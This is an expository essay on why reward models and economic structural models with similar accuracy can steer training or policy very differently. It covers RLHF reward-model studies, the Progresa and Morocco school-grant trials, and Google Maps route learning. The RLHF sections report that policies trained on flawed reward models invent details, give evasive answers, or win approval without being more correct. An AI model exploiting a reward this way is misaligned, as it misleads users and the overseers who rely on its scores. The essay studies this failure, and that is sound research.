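Two reward models can be equally accurate but make very different mistakes. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers used each reward model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The scores from the reward models rose in both runs, but performance on outside tests kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

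The judges chose replies for different reasons. In one of Lai and colleagues' illustrations, someone describes freezing during a presentation, and the better reply is the sympathetic one. A judge may choose that reply because it has bullet points. This choice counts fully toward the judge's accuracy, but a policy trained on its scores will learn to write bullet points.

Lai and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check each judge's reasons against reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct choices by the judge behind the collapse had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other judge. Multiplying accuracy by the share of sound reasons separates them clearly:

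- 74.7% × 41% = 30.6% for the judge whose policy collapsed;
- 74.1% × 60% = 44.5% for the judge whose policy improved.

The remedy is to reward a judge during its own training only when both its choice and its reasons are right. Rewarding correct choices alone raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its share of unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. Under the stricter rule, accuracy reached 76.3% and the unsound share fell to 29%. The policy's average score on outside tests was 53.9 before training, 59.4 after training with the judge rewarded for choices alone, and 61.7 after training with the judge rewarded under the stricter rule. But with a smaller judge trained under the stricter rule, the policy's score on a test of precise instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

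Across the judges in the study, the combined measure correlated at 0.947 with the policy's results, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. That difference is probably exaggerated, because there were only about seven judges and the one behind the collapse may account for much of it. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations used in training and graded the reasons on the benchmark, so the measure partly reflects agreement with one model.

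In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback could raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) explains this as a result of answers having nearly equal rewards. If a judge cannot tell a true answer from a persuasive false one, both get about the same score, and a tiny extra reward for sounding confident decides which answer is optimal. Xu proves that an entropy bonus keeps such small differences in reward from abruptly changing the optimal policy, but it doesn't help the judge recognize the true answer.

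In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured which false or unhelpful answers a reward model encourages. They built reward models from two families of open language models, Qwen and Llama, and matched their accuracy at 79.8%. They used each to train policies from both families, then asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, towns and companies that do not exist. The last column shows how much of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in quality, as scored by two larger reward models.

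| Policy | Reward model | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Gain not matched by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before training) | 83% | 10% | – |
| Llama | none (before training) | 95% | 21% | – |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 43% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 66% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that look diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. Policies trained on it invented far less, but the share of factual questions that the Llama policy answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. The reward models' accuracy did not reflect this difference. The last column depends much more on the policy than on the reward model.

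Both reward models also failed to penalize answers that agree with a user's mistaken suggestion. Training hardly changed how often policies gave such answers, because agreeing didn't raise the score either. An error that affects two answers' scores equally doesn't make training favor either answer, so a reward model can fail to penalize a fault without making it more common.

### Shared lineage

Malik and colleagues concluded that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy. They define lineage narrowly. The reward models that did badly came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which descends from the same Llama 3.1 base model as the policy, Tulu 3. They therefore advise teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model.

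A shared lineage could also be a risk if a policy could more easily exploit the weaknesses of a related reward model. Wang and colleagues tested this with the Qwen and Llama models and a third family. Reward models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, relative to the quality scores. But this advantage existed before any optimization and barely grew when the system selected the best of 256 answers. Reinforcement learning didn't exploit related reward models any more than unrelated ones.

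These findings are compatible, because Malik and colleagues measured performance on tasks, while the second study measured how much of the gain was spurious. The second study also trained every reward model on the same comparisons, with equal shares of answers from all three families. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a mismatch in training prompts also hurt performance. The results of training may therefore depend on whether the reward model has learned to judge the kind of answer the policy writes, with lineage as a rough sign of this, but neither study tests that explanation directly.

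### Accuracy falls as the policy changes

A reward model that is accurate for the starting policy may not be accurate for the policy it is used to train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that good predictions on one distribution of answers do not guarantee good behavior on the distribution that training creates. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show this in a toy problem where each action is a point on a plane. The learned reward ranked the starting policy's actions well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

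More comparisons from the starting policy may not solve this. If no reward model of the chosen form can match the true reward everywhere, fitting it to the old answers puts its mistakes where the old policy seldom went. Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by weighting each comparison between answers a and a′ by

[π(a)/π₀(a)] × [π(a′)/π₀(a′)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the one that wrote the answers. If the current policy writes both answers twice as often as the old one did, their comparison gets a weight of 4. Refitting the reward model with these weights makes it more accurate on current answers without any new labels. In the toy problem, three rounds of this brought the policy close to the best one.

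In a summarization task, a small language model's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with three rounds of training that included refitting the reward model. The method also resets the KL penalty after each round, which lets the policy move further from where it started and probably explains much of the gain. In a separate comparison with one run each, the win rate was 59.6% with standard training and 67.5% with only the penalty reset. Adding the refitted reward model raised it to 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

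The weights in the language experiments were also almost equal. Raw weights vary enormously between long texts, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. That keeps a few comparisons from dominating but removes most of the correction. Weighting also can't help with a kind of answer that is missing from the data, so someone has to label new answers from the current policy to cover it.

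### Forecasting from the policy's own answers

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a property of the reward model alone, so it cannot capture any of these interactions with the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use a measure that does. They treat a small training step as multiplying the probability of each answer by exp(η(r − V)) and rescaling, where η is the step size. The average of any quantity f, such as length or true reward, then changes by approximately

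η Cov(f, r),

where the covariance runs over the policy's own answers to a prompt. If f is the true reward, the gain is η times three numbers: the correlation between the true and learned rewards, the standard deviation of the true reward, and the standard deviation of the learned reward.

The correlation measures a kind of accuracy, but only on answers the policy writes. The spread of the learned reward matters just as much. A reward model with a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 produces a gain proportional to 0.09, while one with a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 produces a gain proportional to 0.5. The less accurate reward model therefore initially improves the policy more than five times as fast.

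Noam Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a reward model gives a policy's outputs nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them accurately. The same reward model can suit one policy and not another, because the spread of scores depends on which outputs the policy produces. Rescaling the scores helps, and GRPO, a common algorithm, divides them by their standard deviation for each prompt. But if the differences within a prompt are mostly noise, rescaling amplifies that noise.

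In the earlier example with the mediocre output, the multiplicative step changes each output's logit in proportion to r − V, without the factor π(y), so the best output gains on the mediocre one from the beginning. With η = 1 per unit of time, the best output reaches 50% after 15 units under the true reward and after 2.3 units when the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output −1. The error still speeds up learning, but the mediocre output no longer causes a long stall, so how much a beneficial error helps depends on the update rule.

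Wang and colleagues tested the covariance forecast in 54 training runs from six starting policies. They made small changes to a reward model, such as raising its scores for headers or lowering them for lists, and fixed their forecasts before training. The forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes in behavior that they predicted consistently, and explained 82% of the variation in headers, lists and length. This excludes two of the eight edited reward models, which led to runaway growth in answer length. Forecasts based on how much each feature added to the score explained only 50%, mainly because they missed changes in length.

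Another way to forecast the result of training is to reuse policies trained on other rewards. With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), so adding rewards corresponds to adding log-probabilities. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this to approximate the policy for a new reward from existing ones. The formula is exact when the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and every policy is optimal. Real training may stop well before the policy is optimal. In the runs with edited reward models, behavior after 200 steps had changed only about a quarter as much as the formula implies.

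Forecasts of quality hold for a shorter time than forecasts of behavior. For six edited reward models, the covariance predicted almost exactly their ranking by change in unearned score (learned reward minus true reward) over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The observed ranking also reversed, so a short trial run would have been just as misleading. Larger reward models again substituted for the true reward.

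The reversal did not occur when the researchers replaced the reward model with one of three better ones. Those forecasts ranked the replacements correctly early in training and at step 200. Most of the edits that went wrong had lowered the score of something the policy did often, and the policy then moved unusually far from its starting point. In a later test, policies again moved further after such a cut, but quality did not fall as they moved, so distance alone doesn't explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues recommend sampling new answers partway through training and recalculating the covariance. When they did this in their own runs, they found that the incentive after one such cut had doubled under one KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one.

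## Field trials and deployed systems

The true reward is also unknown when economists study how families decide whether to send a child to school. Economists judge a model by whether it predicts behavior that was not used to estimate it. In a randomized trial, a researcher can estimate the model on the control group, predict what the treatment group will do, and compare the prediction with the trial's result. Because assignment is random, both groups should have the same preferences on average, so any prediction error larger than sampling error comes from the model.

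Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace this design to a 1985 study by David Wise. A housing experiment had offered rent subsidies to randomly selected low-income families. Wise fitted a model of housing demand to the families who were not offered a subsidy, used it to forecast the subsidy's effect, and compared the forecast with the measured effect. Few economists used this approach over the next two decades.

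Withholding data matters because economists often adjust a model until it fits, so a good fit is weak evidence. In 2016, Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin analyzed this as an incentive problem in which a policymaker rewards modelers for fitting the data and the modelers tailor their models to it. In their numerical example, the policymaker did best by showing the modelers only the control group or only the treatment group.

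### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

In 1997 Mexico began Progresa, a program that pays poor rural families whose children attend school regularly. The government ran part of it as a trial, with 320 villages receiving payments from the fall of 1998 and 186 serving as controls. The monthly payment rose with grade level, from 70 pesos in grade 3 to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in grade 9. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (working paper 2003, journal article 2006), Todd and Wolpin tried to predict the program's effect using data only from families who had not yet received payments.

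School was already free, so the data contained no differences in price from which to extrapolate. But a child at school gives up wages, and wages did differ. Suppose a family sends its child to school when it values this more than the wage w the child could earn. A payment of b for attending then has the same effect as lowering the wage by b. If the value of schooling varies across families with mean α and standard deviation σ, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, attendance rises by

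F((w − α)/σ) − F((w − b − α)/σ).

If w and α are both 600 pesos a month and σ is 400, a payment of 200 raises attendance from 50% to 69%. Comparing families whose children face different wages is enough to estimate α and σ.

In the full model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will attend school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. The couple values consumption, having children, and the children's schooling and help at home, and dislikes sending a child to a distant secondary school. It cannot save or borrow, and it plans ahead until the wife is 59. Each family belongs to one of three types, which the researchers cannot observe directly and which differ in preferences and earning power. To help separate wages from preferences, the researchers assume that distance from a city affects what children can earn but not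 how much parents value the children's time at school or at home.

Todd and Wolpin estimated the model on landless families, using data on both groups' behavior in 1997 and the control group's in 1998. They withheld the data on the treatment group's behavior in 1998, after the payments had begun. The table compares the percentage of treatment-group children who attended school in 1998 with the model's predictions.

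| Children in the treatment group, 1998 | Girls, actual | Girls, predicted | Boys, actual | Boys, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 6–11 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| Age 12–13 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| Age 14–15 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Age 12–15 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Age 13–15, finished primary school but behind for their age | 51.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

(A footnote in the working paper gives the two figures for girls aged 14 to 15 in the opposite order, but only this order agrees with the overall rate for girls.)

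For ages 12 to 15 as a whole, the predictions are within a percentage point of actual attendance, partly because the model predicts too little attendance at 12 and 13 and too much at 14 and 15, and these errors cancel. The largest errors, of 7 and 8 points, are for children who had finished primary school but fallen behind. Many of them were close to dropping out, so a government would especially want to predict their response accurately.

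The next table gives the effect of the payments in percentage points. Todd and Wolpin measured it in three ways: against the control group, against the same villages a year earlier, and with a correction for differences that existed before the trial. They also made three predictions, one for each combination of group and year without payments.

| Children | Measured effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
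| Girls 12–15 | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys 12–15 | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls 12–15, behind for their age | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys 12–15, behind for their age | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
| Girls 13–15, finished primary school but behind | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 13–15, finished primary school but behind | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

The model predicts the effect fairly well for girls but overstates it for boys, because it underestimates how many boys attend without payments. It predicted 68.8% attendance for boys in the 1998 control group, and the actual figure was 72.5%. Its prediction for treated boys was within a percentage point, so checking only that figure would have missed both errors.

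The trial is also a weaker test than these figures suggest, because the comparison for boys has only 262 treated children and 182 controls. Even if each child's attendance were independent of the others', the standard error would be about 4 points, so the measured difference of 3.8 points is compatible with both no effect and an effect of 10 points. In the full sample, which includes families with land, the effect on boys was about as large as the effect on girls. The model may therefore be wrong about boys, or the result in the landless sample may be due to chance.

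Todd and Wolpin judged the model good enough to use in looking for a better subsidy. Nearly all children attend grades 3 to 5 anyway, so they simulated paying only from grade 6 onward, at rates 43% higher. In the simulation, the cost per family stayed about the same, but the share of girls finishing grade 9 rose from 25.8% to 29.3%, and the share of boys from 28.0% to 31.8%. Dropping the early payments without raising the later ones lost almost a third of the gain in schooling, because families had been using the money for younger children to keep older ones in school. Progresa tested only one payment schedule, so its results cannot confirm either prediction.

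### Using the trial to estimate the model

In a 2012 study of Progresa, Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago used the treatment group's response to estimate their model, which let them give the grant and the child's wage separate effects. They found that a peso of grant did more to keep a child in school than a one-peso cut in the child's wage, which contradicts the equivalence that Todd and Wolpin's forecast relied on.

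If a grant has a larger effect than an equal wage cut, a forecast based on wages should be too low, but the forecast for boys was too high. Other differences between the two models could explain this. For example, Attanasio and colleagues treat each child separately and leave out decisions about having more children. Their estimate also does not necessarily mean that families valued participation itself, because Todd and Wolpin report that the model makes the same predictions as one in which participation has no value of its own.

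Researchers who use the treatment group to estimate a model can't also use it to test the model, but sometimes they need it for estimation. For example, some people refuse welfare benefits because they find claiming them embarrassing. Researchers can't measure how strong this feeling is from a control group that was never offered the benefits, so a model estimated on that group alone will overstate how many people claim.

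Another solution is to estimate the model on the treatment group and use it to predict the control group's behavior. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012) did this with teachers in rural India. Treated teachers' pay depended on how many days they came to work, which they proved with time-stamped photographs of themselves and their students. The model accurately predicted attendance among control teachers, who received a flat salary and had no camera. This suggests the money changed the teachers' behavior and the camera had little additional effect. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan also used the model to find a pay schedule that would achieve the same attendance for 22% less money, but again nobody has tried it.

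### The wider record

Todd and Wolpin's survey covers many other attempts to combine models with trials or policy changes. The table lists some that tested a forecast. The Thai and urban Mexican programs were not randomized, so their measured effects are less certain.

| Program | Forecast and outcome |
|---|---|
| Housing vouchers in Boston | correctly predicted where families moved |
| Village credit in Thailand | close on both consumption and investment |
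| Information on pregnancy risk in Mozambique | predicted a rise of 4.8 points in intended contraceptive use; it rose 4.4 |
| Earnings supplement for welfare recipients in Canada | accurate for moves into work in British Columbia, too high in New Brunswick |
| Letting welfare recipients keep more of their earnings, Minnesota | predicted a small fall or a rise in hours worked; they fell substantially |
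| The same reform in Vermont | predicted a rise in welfare use; it did not change |
| Cash transfers in urban Mexico | predicted a fall in the share of spending that goes to food; it rose |

The failure in Minnesota is the most worrying, because some versions of the model fitted the control group very well. These versions included preferences that varied between people, fixed costs of working and a dislike of claiming welfare. They still failed to predict how people would respond to a change in the rules of an existing program, which is a smaller step than introducing a new one.

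Manuela Angelucci and Orazio Attanasio based the failed Mexican food forecast on a standard demand model, in which richer households spend a smaller share of their money on food. The model treats a household as one person with one set of preferences, but the program paid women. When they looked only at households headed by single women, the model's estimates stayed stable after the payments began. They suspect that the transfers gave women more say over spending in the other households. If so, the learned preferences had described a bargain between two people, which the program then changed.

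The table has about as many failures as successes, but it is poor evidence of how often such models succeed. Researchers can more easily publish a model that passes its test, and they can revise one that fails. They can also still see the data they leave out of the estimation. Todd had co-written an evaluation of Progresa's effects on schooling in 2000, two years before the first version of the subsidy forecast, and the choice of utility function depended partly on how well it fitted. The forecast's errors for boys suggest that nobody tuned the model to match the trial, but readers can't verify this.

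In 2014, before Boston changed which public schools each family could apply to, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi published forecasts from their models of school choice. They predicted how the change would affect access to schools, travel and the number of children left without a place. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2021) compares these forecasts with the results. For one of the two grades studied, the structural models did no better than a simple rule of thumb.

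Most of the error came from the forecast of who would apply, which the choice models take as an input. When given the actual applicants, the structural models predicted better than the simple rule, and refitting them to choices made after the reform hardly improved their predictions. Preferences therefore seem to have stayed much the same when the options changed. But the city had to plan without knowing who would apply, so the original errors were the ones that mattered for its planning.

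### Scoring methods by the decisions they lead to

A forecast can miss by several points without changing what a government should do. For this reason, Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, score prediction methods by the welfare that results from using them to choose policy. This is the closest that research on real people has come to measuring regret.

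They imagine a planner in Morocco who must decide which children to offer a school grant. Each method receives the full results of Mexico's trial, the characteristics of Moroccan families, and enrollment for a random half of Morocco's control group. It then recommends a rule π that assigns each child a 1 (offer the grant) or a 0, based on characteristics x such as age and sex. Morocco later ran its own trial, called Tayssir, and Gechter and colleagues use it to estimate the rule's welfare:

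W(π) = E[ π(x) · (Y₁ − Y₀ − C) ].

Here Y₁ and Y₀ are the child's enrollment with and without the grant, and C is the cost of the grant in the same units. We don't know the best possible W, so we can't calculate the regret of a single rule. But it cancels when we compare two rules, so the difference in their welfare is the difference in their regret. Only children whom the two rules treat differently affect the comparison. A method can badly misestimate the size of an effect without losing any welfare, as long as it is right about whether the effect exceeds the cost.

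Gechter and colleagues value a year of schooling at about $1,000 in future earnings, so a year's grant costs the equivalent of 0.09 to 0.15 years of schooling, depending on the child's age. The planner pays it for every eligible child who enrolls, including those who would have enrolled anyway. Where 95% of young children already attend, a grant that brought in all the rest would add an average of 0.05 years of schooling per child, at a cost equivalent to 0.09 years.

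They tested four methods:

- *Age and sex.* Measure the effect in Mexico for each age and sex, and assume it is the same in Morocco.
- *Random forest.* Do the same with a machine learning method that also uses traits such as parents' education, earlier enrollment and family size.
- *Static structural model.* Use only Moroccan data, and treat a child with a grant like one whose family has a higher income and who could earn a lower wage.
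- *Dynamic structural model.* Model the choice between school and work each year until age 17, following Attanasio and colleagues.

The table compares the resulting rules with the age-and-sex rule, in percentage points. Standard errors for welfare are in brackets.

| Rule | Share of children offered the grant | Enrollment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 13% to 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic structural model | 0.1% | −1.7 | −0.4 (0.8) |
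| Random forest | 38% | +1.1 | −1.8 (0.9) |
| Static structural model | 45% | −1.8 | −4.6 (0.9) |
| Every child | 100% | +3.5 | −6.5 (1.0) |

A reduced-form method and a structural method tie for best, and the other two methods do clearly worse, so the results favor neither side of the economists' dispute. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the random forest, one of the two weaker and more flexible methods, learned quirks of the Mexican program, which they call contextual overfitting. They think the estimates from the other, the static model, were too volatile. The static model offered the grant to three times as many children as the age-and-sex rule did, but enrollment was lower because it chose the wrong children.

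The dynamic model's tie for first place is less impressive than it looks, because the model recommended the grant for practically nobody. It predicted reasonable gains in enrollment, but almost none large enough to justify the cost. A rule of never giving the grant would have scored equally well without any data. At this cost the grant is barely worthwhile even for the children who benefit most, so a good method has little room to outperform others in Morocco.

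The ranking also depends on what the planner values. This measure of welfare counts the grant only as a cost and ignores its benefit to the poor families who receive it. If the planner valued a dollar to those families as much as a dollar in the budget, the benefit would cancel the cost, and enrollment would be the right score. Offering the grant to every child would then do best of the five rules. The methods' recommendations would also change, since the age-and-sex method recommends the grant for 97% of children when it ignores the cost.

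The $1,000 figure may also be too low. Gechter and colleagues assume that a year of school raises average earnings of $1,578 a year by 10%. Over 40 years, at a 5% discount rate, the extra earnings are worth about $2,700 if they start immediately, and $1,000 only if they start about twenty years later. A higher figure would make the grant cheaper relative to its benefits and favor the rules that offer it more widely.

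Gechter and colleagues call these results preliminary. They come from one pair of countries, although the team had prepared data from seven programs. Mexico's payments depended on attendance, whereas *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (2023) describes Morocco's as a nudge rather than a strictly conditional transfer. A structural model that treats the grant as a payment for attending therefore predicts the response to a somewhat different offer. The scoring method is more valuable than this first ranking, and anyone with two trials of similar programs can use it.

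### Google Maps and serialized fiction

Companies that deploy learned rewards usually judge them by how well they predict behavior. The largest published example is Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Matt Barnes and colleagues learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips on road networks around the world. They report that it improved route quality by 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers.

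Route quality here means how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveler took. The percentages are relative gains, so a 16% improvement would raise a match rate of 50% to 58%. Exact matching is a sensible measure for a company that wants to suggest routes people will accept, but it is strict. A route that differs by one side street counts as a miss even if the traveler would have been equally happy with it.

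A high match rate does not show that the system has learned what travelers want. Potential shaping could add 5 to the reward of every road leading into one junction and subtract 5 from every road leading out. The system would recommend the same routes as before, and more trips on the same network could not correct the error.

With so many parameters, the reward can also encode facts unrelated to preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the system learned a large positive reward for it. This corrected the route, which is what Google needed. But the reward compensated for the map error and didn't reflect any special liking for the road. If someone fixed the map without retraining the reward, the system might send people out of their way to use that road.

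Matching what people do can also preserve their mistakes. If most drivers don't know about a faster road, a system that avoids it will match their trips but save them no time. Some of the agreement between an app's routes and drivers' trips may also exist because drivers followed the app's earlier directions. To measure regret, Google would have to offer comparable travelers different routes and find out which they preferred afterward.

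Trials are similarly limited as evidence for claims about welfare. In the simulated entry problem, two models with badly wrong costs both predicted the effect of a fixed subsidy perfectly, so a trial of that subsidy would have validated both. The Progresa grants were fixed sums too, so an accurate forecast of attendance is weak evidence of how much of families' satisfaction comes from having a child in school now and how much from having an educated child later.

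The same issue arises in recent work on serialized fiction, which people read for pleasure. Lee and colleagues infer what readers enjoy from whether they continue to the next episode, with stopping as the anchor action. After a cliffhanger, readers may continue because the next episode is good or because not knowing what happens would annoy them. With this anchor, the next episode's estimated reward includes both the enjoyment of reading it and the avoided annoyance. The model could therefore predict perfectly how many people read on and still overstate how much they enjoy it, and a publisher who trusted its estimates would commission more cliffhangers.
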